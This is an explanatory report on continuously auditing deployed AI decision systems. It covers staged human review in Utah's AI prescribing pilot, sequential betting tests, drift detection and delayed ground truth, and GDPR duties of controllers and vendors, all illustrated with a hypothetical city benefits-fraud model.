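The city can also use the checked cases to improve the next test. The 60 paper applications with missing rents can become a regression test, a set of old failures that every new version must handle correctly before release. The city should store them apart from the random sample, because a collection of past failures can't show how often the model fails in general. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want findings from the deployed system to change the requirements and training as well as the tests. The city could, for example, add a written requirement that the model never treat a missing answer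 as zero.

### How often to check

A program can compare flag rates every night at almost no cost. Having investigators check 500 applications every night would be wasteful, and most appeals would still be pending. So a continuous audit has to run each measure on its own schedule. A prescribing pilot in Utah bases the frequency of human checks on the number of patients and the results so far.

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the system can choose only from a short list of creams and other treatments for the skin. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out three stages:

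| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation to a human |

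To reach the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company must report a critical failure or a severe adverse event within 24 hours. Automatic prescribing then pauses, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. Outside firms and academic health organisations also review decision logs with patients' identities removed. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

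This plan is better than a fixed calendar because it puts most of the physicians' time where least is known. But the samples are small. A system that physicians would disagree with one time in ten over the long run still has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 patients. Seeing no serious adverse events in 500 patients is enough to rule out only rates above about 0.6%. In the third stage, suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes the same mistake in five of them. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of those five in a given month, and 79% over three months. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be much too slow for a drug that could kill someone.

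Agreement is also an imperfect ground truth. A physician who approves a prescription has seen what the system chose, and may approve a treatment they wouldn't have picked. It takes weeks to see whether the patient's skin improves. A sample of prescriptions also omits people the system wrongly decided not to treat, much as the city's checks on flagged applications omit the errors the model missed.

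Utah has set stricter limits elsewhere. Legion Health's system, which only renews existing prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic, another renewal service, used to qualify for lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own. This is a clear improvement because 250 prescriptions in total might include only five for a rarely used group. The Utah Office of AI Policy also reports that the state's Medical Board has raised concerns about how the prescribing pilots are supervised, and that the office and the board have met to work through them.

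The city could adopt a similar schedule. Two investigators would review each of the first 100 flags before anyone's payment stopped, and one would review each of the next 500 after payment had stopped. From then on, the auditor would draw a monthly sample that always included some unflagged applications. The city should return to the first stage when it gets a new version of the model, because the earlier results come from the old version.

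### Costs, scattered logs and other obstacles

Practitioners who monitor AI systems report that much of this is hard to do. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected their views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the report in March as NIST AI 800-4. The team began with 23 papers and drafted a list of monitoring categories. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops, with 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside specialists and a larger group of 157. It then extended its reading to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. This produced six categories, shown here with examples from the city:

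| Category | What it measures | Example from the city |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of flags that are right |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Scores that arrive late or not at all |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often caseworkers overrule a flag |
| Security | Exposure to attacks and misuse | Applicants who trade tips for lowering their scores |
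| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Whether the model still never receives nationality |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Families who stop applying for benefits they are owed |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the topic. The city's audit mainly covers functionality. It touches on human factors if the auditor also compares caseworkers' decisions, but it would miss problems such as an attack on the vendor's servers.

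Workshop participants repeatedly raised cost as a problem, particularly where people have to review outputs. If one investigation takes three hours, the city's 300 checks on unflagged applications take 900 hours, or about half a year's work for one employee. A benefits office that is already behind will struggle to spend that time on applications that are nearly all in order. Participants also said it is hard to hire people who know what to monitor, and some doubted that organisations have much reason to report their own incidents.

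Another barrier is that the records are held in different places. The city's scores are on the vendor's servers, the investigators' findings are in the city's database, and a tribunal may hold the appeals. The auditor can combine them easily if all three use the same application number. If the tribunal files appeals by surname instead, more of the foreign applicants' appeals will fail to match, because clerks spell foreign names in more than one way. It will then look as if foreign applicants rarely win. The city can avoid this with almost no effort by requiring a common number before release, whereas matching thousands of old records by hand could take months.

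Rao and colleagues also list missing ground truth, hard-to-detect drift, vendors who release new versions quickly, and the risk that monitoring invades people's privacy. User feedback is a poor substitute for a sample. One participant said people either ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. The workshops raised questions about how often to monitor, including "Does continuous really mean continuous?", but produced no agreed answer.

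The NIST report collects opinions from people who chose to attend and from papers the team selected, and it focuses on generative AI. It is good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common they are or which does the most damage. Most of the barriers it lists are much smaller for a system like the city's, which gives one number per application, than for a chatbot or an agent.

Participants also wanted "deviation thresholds", limits that trigger a review when a system departs from its baseline. The city has such limits but would still have to interpret the next result. Suppose it repairs the data feed, checks another 200 flagged applications and finds errors in 72 of them, or 36%, up from 30%. A gap of at least six points would appear about one time in five even if the repair had made no difference.

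## How an auditor tells a real change from chance

An auditor who tests a system every week has 52 chances a year to mistake random variation for a fault. Suppose each test has a 5% false alarm rate, so a system that meets its norm still fails one test in twenty on average. If the weekly samples are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%.

Pooling each week's cases with all the earlier ones can still produce too many false alarms if the auditor rechecks the result every week. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated 1,000 series of up to 1,000 observations with a known average, and recalculated an ordinary confidence limit as the data came in. When they checked the limit once, it was wrong at most 10% of the time, as intended. With repeated checks, the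 share of series with at least one false alarm soon passed 10%.

The traditional remedy is to divide the permitted 5% among the tests. With 52 tests, each gets about 0.1%. If nobody knows how long the audit will run, the shares have to keep shrinking. Under one schedule that Podkopaev and Ramdas examine, each test gets half the share of the one before, so the first gets 2.5% and the tenth gets about 0.005%, which is so small that only a very large fault would set off an alarm.

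Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that this kind of statistical problem is central to auditing, which they describe as "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". A constraint is a norm in measurable form, such as a maximum share of wrong refusals. The auditor keeps estimating the risk that the system is breaking the constraint, rather than passing or failing it on one figure, and someone steps in when that risk gets too high. Their position paper reports no new experiments. They acknowledge that many constraints don't exist yet, since much work on AI safety assumes that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". Where a constraint does exist, statisticians have methods that let an auditor check the data as often as they like.

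### Betting against the norm

One such method treats the audit as a series of bets. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a sceptic who bets imaginary money that a system is unfair. If the sceptic wins a lot, that is evidence that the system is unfair.

Suppose a benefits agency refuses 25 applications a day, and an independent reviewer re-examines every refusal. The norm allows 5% of refusals to be wrong, and the auditor bets that the true rate is 10%. The auditor starts with a capital of 1 and stakes all of it on every case. A wrong refusal is twice as likely at a rate of 10% as at 5%, so each one doubles the capital. A correct refusal is slightly less likely at 10% than at 5% (90% against 95%), so each one multiplies the capital by 90/95, or about 0.947. The auditor raises an alarm if the capital reaches 20.

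If exactly 5% of refusals are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the auditor breaks even on average. If fewer are wrong, the auditor loses on average.

Capital rarely grows twentyfold through fair bets. Imagine 100 auditors who each start with 1 and stop if they reach 20. Fair bets keep their combined capital at 100 on average. If more than five auditors reached 20 on average, they alone would hold more than 100, which is impossible because the others can't have less than zero. So on average at most 5% ever reach 20, however long they bet. This is Ville's inequality. The 5% limit applies to the whole audit, so an auditor can check the results after every case without exceeding it.

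After 100 cases with 5 errors, the auditor's capital has shrunk to about 0.19. With 10 errors it is about 8, which is suspicious but below the alarm threshold of 20. With 12 errors it is about 35, so the auditor has raised the alarm. The alarm remains in effect even if a run of correct refusals later brings the capital back below 20.

The auditor has to fix each bet before seeing the result, and an auditor who chooses badly can miss a real breach. If 7% of refusals are wrong, the agency is breaking the norm, but an auditor who bets on 10% slowly loses money, because that bet makes money only if the true rate is above about 7.2%. One solution is to put half of the starting capital on 7% and half on 10%. If the true rate is 10%, this delays the alarm only slightly, from about 145 cases to about 165.

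Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake after every result, using only earlier results. Their test compares two groups, taking one decision from each at a time:

new capital = old capital × [1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁)]

Here Y₀ is 1 if the model flags the person from the first group and 0 if it doesn't, Y₁ is the same for the person from the second group, and λ is the stake. With λ at 0.5, a flag for only the first person multiplies the capital by 1.5, a flag for only the second halves it, and flagging both or neither leaves it unchanged. If the model flags both groups equally often, gains and losses balance. With a negative λ, the auditor bets that the model flags the second group more often.

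The researchers tried the betting method on data about credit defaults, US incomes and health insurance. Repeating a conventional test after each batch without correction produced far too many false alarms. A correction that halved the permitted error each time made the conventional test slow. For any given false alarm rate, the betting method nearly always detected the unfair model first.

### Small breaches and small groups

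The capital grows faster the further the system's true rate is above the norm. At a true rate of 10%, each case adds on average 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln(90/95), or about 0.0207, to the logarithm of the capital. The auditor raises an alarm when these additions total ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 145 cases. At 25 refusals a day, the alarm comes after about six days. For a group that makes up 4% of the refusals, or one a day, it comes after about 145 days.

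The table gives the same calculation for three true rates, assuming that the auditor bets on the right one each time:

| True rate of wrong refusals | Cases until an alarm | All refusals (25 a day) | Group with 4% of refusals (1 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | about 800 | 32 days | more than two years |
| 10% | about 145 | 6 days | about 145 days |
| 20% | about 21 | 1 day | 21 days |

These are typical times, and chance can make any one audit faster or slower. The agency's overall figures would barely reflect a change in the small group. If that group's rate doubles from 5% to 10% while everyone else's stays at 5%, the overall rate rises only to 5.2%.

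Testing many groups separately also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 groups and an alarm limit of 20 for each, the auditor could expect up to one false alarm even if every group's rate met the norm. Raising the limit to 400 brings the chance of any false alarm back to 5%, but then an alarm for a group with one refusal a day takes about 290 days. The agency can't shorten this by sampling more refusals, because it already reviews all of them. It could accept more false alarms for small groups and treat each alarm as a reason to read the files, or the auditor could submit invented applications to get more data.

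Experiments also show that smaller violations take more cases to detect. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) audited models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The norm allowed a model's rates for men and women to differ by at most 5 percentage points, and the auditor could submit up to 4,000 cases. When the true gap was 17 points, the audit needed about 190 cases on average and was right in all 20 runs. When the gap was 9 points, it needed about 2,350 cases and reached no verdict in a quarter of the runs.

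In another comparison, the researchers included only people who actually earned that much, which left 3,362 usable cases in one dataset. When the gap was about 8 points, 70% to 80% of those audits were inconclusive, but only 2 of the 160 audits based on the models' decisions gave a wrong verdict.

### Faults that begin late

A betting test that starts on a system's first day can become very slow to detect faults that appear later. The auditor's capital shrinks while the agency just meets its norm, and after 200 cases, or eight days, it is typically down to about 0.035. If the rate of wrong refusals then jumps to 10%, the auditor has to win back the losses first, so an alarm takes about 300 more cases instead of 145. If the jump came after a year at 5%, the alarm would take nearly ten months.

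As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new game at every step and raising an alarm when any game reaches the limit. The games that began just before the fault have had little time to lose money. But with a new game every day, one will eventually win by luck, so the auditor can no longer promise a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Instead, the auditor can promise that the average time until a false alarm is at least as many days as the alarm limit. A limit of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 days. A limit of 1,000 guarantees 1,000 days and would still let the auditor detect a jump to 10% in about 13 days, so it seems a good choice for a permanent audit.

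Tests based on a running average can also be slow to detect a change. If a system gets 5% of its first 1,000 cases wrong and 15% after that, its average error rate since the start doesn't pass 10% until after another 1,000 cases.

### Changes in the inputs

All these tests require knowing which decisions were wrong. Inputs are available immediately, so many organisations check whether new inputs still resemble old ones. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a training text on an EU website, recommends this check because inputs may change visibly before performance drops.

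According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), which deals with credit scoring, the most widely used measure is the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of the old cases in category j, and Pⱼ is the share of the new ones. By a common rule of thumb, a result below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The formula is unusable when a category is empty in one of the two periods, because the result is then infinite.

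Suppose 10% of the hypothetical city's applications used to come on paper. If the share rises to 20%, the PSI is 0.08, and if it rises to 30%, the PSI is 0.27. In the audit described earlier, the data feed turned missing rents on paper forms into zeros, so doubling the share of paper forms would roughly double the number of people harmed. Yet under the rule of thumb, a PSI of 0.08 counts as no substantial change. If paper forms instead fell from 30% to 10%, the PSI would again be 0.27, and the auditor would get a warning even though fewer people were being harmed.

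The PSI also gives many false alarms on small samples. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily checks on US income data that never changed, with an alarm limit of 0.2. Samples of 50 cases produced an alarm on all 30 days, samples of 100 on 29 days, and samples of 200 on fewer than two. With 50 cases in ten categories, each category should hold about five but may easily hold two or nine, which raises the PSI even though nothing has changed. The city gets about 55 applications a day, so a nightly PSI would be nearly useless, while a weekly one would probably be fine.

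Singh used one dataset and five runs per setting. Singh also concludes that stricter limits reduced false alarms for three other drift tests, but the paper's tables give identical counts with and without the stricter limits.

Even a real change in the inputs may do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas fed distorted images of handwritten digits to a model trained on clean ones, and tested whether its error rate had risen by more than 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the image consistently raised the error rate that much, although it probably looks the least serious to a person. Their method compares error rates rather than images. Suppose a model got 10% of cases wrong in testing, its true error rate could be as high as 12.5% given statistical uncertainty, and the allowed rise is 5 points. The auditor raises an alarm only when the lower limit for the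 live error rate passes 17.5%.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows that a drift monitor can raise an alarm over a harmless change and miss a harmful one. The study used chest X-ray models that turn each image into a long list of numbers, from which a final layer calculates the findings. The researchers altered the numbers only in ways that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. A drift monitor on the numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs raised none. In a second pair of models, the researchers shifted the outputs directly. In the four trials with the larger shifts, the predictions got worse and the output monitor raised an alarm every time, but the monitor on the internal numbers never did. Because the researchers made these changes artificially, the results don't show how often either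 mistake happens.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at an Ontario hospital network before and after COVID-19 arrived. A drift detector registered the change after some delay, while the model's average accuracy stayed about the same. That average covered 14 findings, and in further experiments the scores for single findings moved more than the averages did. Detection also depended on sample size. When the researchers artificially raised the share of male patients, they never detected the change in samples of 500 images, but they did in samples of 4,000 once the share had risen by 40%.

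Harm can also occur when the inputs don't change. If a new law alters which housing costs count, next month's applications may look exactly like last month's and the PSI may be zero, but the model will still apply the old rule. Measuring input drift therefore can't prove or rule out harm. Kore and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to pay for more right answers, which is probably its best use. The city could check 100 extra applications whenever the weekly PSI jumps, as long as it keeps up its regular random checks when the PSI is flat.

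### When the right answers come late

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives typical times for the true outcome of a case to become known. Card fraud usually comes to light within days, insurance claims take months to years, and some medical outcomes take years.

Any delay in learning which refusals were wrong adds directly to the detection time. If the delay is 90 days and the error rate jumps to 10%, the alarm comes after about 96 days instead of six. By then the agency has refused 2,400 people, about 240 of them wrongly, compared with about 15 wrong refusals if it had learned of errors immediately.

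*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested this with a model that handled 300 cases a day and gradually got worse. When answers arrived immediately, the detector raised an alarm soon after the decline began. A one-week wait for answers delayed the alarm by about a week. With a one-month wait, the detector never raised an alarm during the simulation, which covered only about 33 days. It might well have done so in the second month, but the model would have kept making mistakes until then.

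An auditor never learns whether some refusals were correct. A cautious auditor can count all of these as correct, so that missing answers can't cause a false alarm, but this makes detection slower. If 10% of refusals are wrong and a fifth of all cases stay unresolved, an alarm takes about 525 cases instead of 145.

An auditor can also estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model gives each of 100 flagged applications a 60% chance of containing an error, the auditor expects 60 of the flags to be right. This works while the model's probabilities are accurate. After a change in the law, perhaps only 40 of the flags are right, but the estimate is still 60. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that such estimates are typically too high when the relation between inputs and right answers changes, which is when an auditor most needs them.

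An auditor can use a few true answers to correct a model's guesses about the rest. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues used one case with a true answer and 15 without at each step. A second model guessed the missing answers, and the researchers used the true ones to correct its guesses, much as caseworkers' labels correct an AI judge.

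| | Norm broken at step | Alarm with true answers only | Alarm with guesses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 600 | about 800 | about 760 |
| Chatbot questions | 280 | about 530 | about 500 |

The guesses shortened the delay by 20% for images and 12% for the chatbot, a modest gain for little extra work. In the image experiment, a method that used no true answers never raised an alarm. The researchers' usual settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a stricter auditor would have to wait longer. Their method also needs some true answers at every step, so it doesn't help if all the true answers arrive 90 days late.

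### What the guarantees assume

The 5% guarantee accounts for chance but not for errors in the data. Suppose only 4% of the agency's refusals are wrong, but the reviewer also mistakenly overturns 3% of the correct ones. The auditor will then record an error rate of 6.9%. With a suitable bet, the auditor will eventually accuse an agency that meets its norm, and reviewing more cases makes this false accusation more likely.

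The betting test also assumes that the chance of an error is at most 5% on every case, regardless of what happened on earlier cases, but real errors often cluster. If a faulty letter template causes 8 wrong refusals among one day's 25, the capital grows about a hundredfold that day, although the agency may still finish the year well under 5%. Whether this is a false alarm depends on whether the norm limits the yearly average or the risk to each applicant, so the agency has to decide in advance which of these the norm limits.

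*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that, in simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, its detectors typically took 119 to 144 steps to notice a sudden 20-point drop in specificity. The researchers then set alarm limits on real data that they had shuffled, which removes any pattern over time. When they ran the same data in its original order, 68% to 99% of the runs produced a false alarm, partly because neighbouring cases resembled each other and partly because the data did change over time, though not in the way the detectors were meant to find. Limits set on data in the original order got rid of the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all of the faults the researchers had added. An auditor should therefore try a test on several months of the system's own records, in their original order, before relying on it.

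Pitsiorlas and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping limits have no exact guarantee, because they borrowed the limits from a simpler kind of test. Chugg and colleagues prove a guarantee for their test, but the test may miss a gap between groups that lasts only a few weeks.

The error rate at the time of an alarm is also a poor estimate of how bad the fault is. The auditor stops when errors have been unusually frequent, so 12 errors in 100 cases probably overstates the true rate. The auditor needs a fresh sample to estimate how many people the agency is wrongly refusing. Testing a repaired system also requires a fresh sample, with the auditor's capital reset to 1. Vadlamani and colleagues count the whole audit as a success if the repaired system passes.

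## What data protection law requires of controllers and processors

The hypothetical city has legal as well as practical reasons to check its model, because every application contains personal data and the city is the controller. The phrase "continuous audit" doesn't appear in the GDPR, and neither does a maximum error rate or a timetable for checking a model's outputs. But several articles set duties that a controller can hardly meet with documents written before release:

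| Article | What the controller must do | Evidence from use that the city may need |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(d) | Keep personal data accurate, and correct or erase what is wrong | How often the rent the model receives differs from the rent on the form |
| 5(2) | Be able to demonstrate that it follows the principles in Article 5 | Dated results, with the sample and the model version |
| 22 | Limit fully automated decisions with serious effects, and protect the people they affect | How often caseworkers depart from the score |
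| 24(1) | Take appropriate measures, and review and update them where necessary | Whether the repair to the data feed worked |
| 25(1) | Build data protection into the design, and keep applying it during use | Whether nationality is still absent from the inputs after an update |
| 32(1)(d) | Regularly test whether security measures work | Whether a stranger can get an applicant's details out of the chatbot |
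| 35(11) | Review the processing against the DPIA, at least when the risk changes | Whether as many flags are right as the DPIA assumed |

Only Article 32 explicitly requires regular testing, and it covers only security. It binds processors too, so the vendor has to test its own security whether or not the city asks. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that a breach doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate. The court also held that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate, which would be hard without test records.

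Article 35(11) comes closest to requiring an audit of behaviour, because the controller has to compare the processing with its DPIA. Suppose the city's DPIA justified delaying some payments by assuming that at least half of the flags would be right. The six-month audit found that only 30% were, which the city could not have learned from the DPIA alone.

### How often a controller has to check

Official guidance is more specific than the law. In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, the EU's data protection authorities recommended, as good practice, regular quality checks and "algorithmic auditing", which means testing whether a system performs as intended without discriminatory or unjustified results. The EDPB's Guidelines 4/2019, on Article 25, suggest that controllers could use percentages of false positives or false negatives to show that their safeguards work. A controller may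 choose other methods but should expect an authority to ask why.

The GDPR requires only "appropriate" measures, and reviews only "where necessary", and Articles 25 and 32 allow a controller to consider the cost. A controller could cite these provisions to justify less checking, which is reasonable for a library that recommends novels but hard to defend for a city whose mistakes can leave people without rent money. The text does not oblige the city to check every night, but the most reasonable reading is that the city must check outputs periodically and after important changes, and be able to justify the interval it chose.

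*Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a chapter of Almada's textbook, treats Articles 25 and 32 as continuing duties. It distinguishes between detecting risks before they cause harm (*ex ante*) and afterwards (*ex post*). For example, a university that starts teaching in Chinese can anticipate that its model for predicting students' results will ignore their language skills. Growth can also make a tolerable fault serious. With a 1% error rate, a system that makes 1,000 predictions a day makes ten mistakes a day, but 10,000 if it grows to a million predictions a day.

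Almada argues that controllers can't rely on anticipation alone, because some risks become known only after someone has been harmed. To find those risks, a controller needs logs and has to talk to the people who operate the system and the people it affects. The city might have anticipated its problem with missing rents by watching a clerk type in a paper form. Once it has found the first wrong flags, it can no longer claim that later ones were unforeseeable.

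The chapter accepts temporary workarounds, such as handling some cases by hand, if the organisation is really dealing with the underlying problem. It also argues that failing to install an update that fixes a known risk may breach the duty of data protection by design. So the city has to install such updates and check the new version, and can't refuse them to keep an old audit valid.

### Wrong data and wrong predictions

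If an applicant pays €700 a month in rent but the model receives a rent of zero, the personal data is inaccurate and Article 5(1)(d) plainly applies. The article's requirements are less clear when all the inputs are correct and the model flags someone who made no mistake, because the score may correctly indicate that the application resembles past faulty ones.

The UK's data protection regulator, which applies a nearly identical law, distinguishes the accuracy of personal data from "statistical accuracy", or how often a model is right. In its view, a model doesn't have to be right every time to satisfy the accuracy principle, but it has to be accurate enough for its use to be fair. A checklist that Galdon Clavell wrote for the EDPB instead lists false positives and false negatives under the accuracy principle itself, Article 5(1)(d). The controller needs to know the error rates under either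 view. The label attached to a score matters more to an auditor than this disagreement, because "suspected fraudster" would be unjustified for most flagged applicants, while "selected for a check" is accurate for all of them.

### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A controller may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, people must at least be able to get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The city would normally need a law that authorises its decisions and includes suitable safeguards.

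Article 22 may apply to the city even if a written rule says that caseworkers make the final decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

The city can use its logs to see what its caseworkers actually do. Investigators found errors in 60 of the 200 flagged applications they checked. If caseworkers had refused payment in 62 of those 200 cases, they were probably reading the case papers, but if they had refused it in 190, they would effectively have been following the score. Almada points out that overseers may be afraid to override a system because they would fall behind with their work or annoy their bosses, so the city should also check whether caseworkers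 have enough time to disagree.

Automatically selecting the people with the highest scores for investigation could also be a decision under Article 22, if the investigation affects them seriously enough. A check that nobody notices probably doesn't, but one that stops a family's only income for six weeks probably does.

### What the vendor owes the city

Under Article 28, a controller may use only processors that give sufficient guarantees that they will protect the data. The two sides need a contract, and the GDPR fixes some of its contents. Those minimum terms would leave the city short of evidence, so it should add to them:

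| Article | What the vendor has to accept | What the city should add |
|---|---|---|
| 28(2) and (4) | Use other processors only with the city's authorisation, and bind them to the same duties | A current list of them, and notice before any change |
| 28(3)(a) | Process the data only on the city's documented instructions | An explicit ban on training products for other customers |
| 28(3)(f) | Help the city with security, data breaches and the DPIA | Test results for each new version, before the city starts using it |
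| 28(3)(g) | Delete or return the data when the service ends | The scores and version numbers in a readable file, before deletion |
| 28(3)(h) | Provide the information needed to show compliance, and allow audits and inspections | A regular export of all scores, and a test account for invented applications |

The audit right in Article 28(3)(h) covers only the vendor's duties as a processor, such as following instructions and keeping data secure. If the city asks to measure recall in the southern districts, the vendor could reply that this isn't one of those duties. The city needs that figure to meet its own duties as controller, but it would be in a much better position if the contract mentioned recall. The GDPR also doesn't specify who pays for an audit, and a contractual fee of €50,000 per inspection could make the right worthless.

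The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has said that unequal bargaining power doesn't justify accepting terms that break the GDPR. If a vendor won't allow any audit, a city can't lawfully use it as a processor.

The vendor may in turn rent its model from a larger company, which runs it on a third company's servers. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024), the city has to verify that each company in such a chain offers sufficient guarantees, however low the risk, but the depth of the check may vary with the risk. According to IAPP's *Controllers, processors and subprocessors in chains*, processors have to give the controller details of every subprocessor in the chain.

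The city doesn't have to investigate every subprocessor from scratch. Lexgo's *New EDPB guidelines on controllers obligations in the data processing chain* explains that a controller may rely on what its first processor tells it, and should ask for more or verify the information if necessary. The controller must decide case by case whether to request a copy of a subprocessor's contract. The first processor remains fully liable to the controller for the subprocessors' work. A recent security certificate may be enough for a company that stores only encrypted backups. The city should at least see the results of security tests for the company whose model reads the applications, and find out how long that company keeps the text.

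Mondaq's *Developments in data protection law new EDPB guidelines and opinions* interprets the EDPB opinion as requiring periodic reviews and rejecting the common practice of signing an agreement and considering the matter closed. But these reviews concern how the companies protect the data, so a processor could pass every one of them while 70% of the model's flags were wrong.

The city also has to consider how the model was trained. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB said that organisations using a model someone else trained on personal data should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer broke the law in training it. For example, they can ask where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The riskier the use, the more detailed the assessment should be. If the trained model is anonymous, so that nobody is reasonably likely to extract personal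 data from it, unlawful training doesn't by itself make its later use unlawful. The assessment concerns past training, so the result usually won't change from month to month. The city can do it once for each model and repeat it if a regulator rules against the developer.

### A vendor that uses the logs for itself

The vendor holds the city's applications and scores, which would help it improve its product. When it uses them to find out why the city's scores arrive late, it is following the city's instructions and remains a processor. If it decides on its own to use them to train a model for 30 other cities, Article 28(10) makes it a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal basis and must inform the applicants, and it may also have broken its contract with the city.

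The city can't solve this just by giving permission, because handing over the data for the vendor's purposes is a separate use that also needs a legal basis. In January 2024, Denmark's data protection authority decided a case about 53 municipalities whose schools used Google's laptops and software. It accepted that they could pass pupils' data to Google to provide the service and keep it secure, but found no legal basis for passing it on so that Google could improve its products, measure their performance or develop new features. The authority directed its order at the municipalities, so a city may face enforcement as well as its vendor.

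Monitoring makes this boundary harder to draw, because the vendor needs to see live results to find faults early. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, which gives the vendor its own reason to want logs and may make it a controller for that monitoring. The city could reduce the problem by instructing the vendor to count faults inside the city's part of the system and keep only the totals. The vendor may need to know, for example, that 4% of rent fields arrived blank in March, but not whose they were.

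### The checklist written for the EDPB

*Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) gives controllers detailed guidance on what to audit. The EDPB commissioned the project at the Spanish authority's initiative, but an external expert wrote the checklist. According to a notice on the project's page, the views don't necessarily reflect the EDPB's official position. Following the checklist is therefore voluntary, and completing it doesn't prove compliance.

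The auditor begins with a *model card*, which summarizes the system's purpose, data, method, error rates and ways to appeal. The auditor then moves on to a *system map*, which shows how the model fits into the wider software and the decisions people make with it. The next step is to look for places where bias could enter, from the choice of data to the use of the predictions, and test for it. For high-risk systems, Galdon Clavell also strongly recommends an adversarial audit after release, using techniques such as fake profiles and data from users.

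Most questions refer to the GDPR. Version histories fall under Article 5(2), for example, and a comparison with less intrusive alternatives under Article 35(7)(b). Many ask only whether a document or procedure exists, which a requirements review could establish. Others need evidence of how the system behaves, such as whether error rates differ between groups or whether the model's results still match the real-life processes it is meant to represent.

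Galdon Clavell suggests starting with two simple measures to compare groups. The *risk difference* is one group's rate minus the other's, and the *risk ratio* is one rate divided by the other. The city's model flagged 10% of applications in the south and 6% in the north, so the risk difference is 4 percentage points and the risk ratio is 1.67. Yet the south passed the city's test, because its rate was only 1.25 times the city average. The checklist has no pass mark for either measure, so the city has to decide how large a gap it will accept.

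Galdon Clavell says an audit should produce an internal report, a public report and later periodic reports. She doesn't set an interval for repeating the audit, but the public report has to propose one, along with the measures to use. Follow-up reports should show that the developers have kept testing for bias and controlling the system's impact. Unlike financial auditors, these auditors also propose remedies and monitor whether the organisation carries them out. This makes their work more useful but somewhat less independent, because at the next audit they will be judging their own advice.

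The checklist's questions for inspectors have the same five headings as guidance that the Spanish authority published in January 2021: identification and transparency, purpose, foundations, data management, and verification. Under the Spanish guidance, auditors choose items from the list according to the system and its risks. This is sensible because answering every question would leave a small organisation little time for measurement.

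The Spanish authority published separate guidance on AI agents in 2026. Agents make traceability much harder. If the city's chatbot could look up a file, search the web and send an email, it might pass an applicant's data to three companies while handling one request. An auditor would need a record of each step, including what the chatbot sent and to whom, because the final answer could be correct even if the chatbot had disclosed the applicant's medical condition to a search engine.

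### Audits use personal data too

An auditor who checks 500 applications reads details of 500 people's rent, income and family problems. The GDPR applies to that reading as much as to the scoring. If the city sends chatbot conversations to a second company's AI model for marking, that company becomes another processor for the city to verify.

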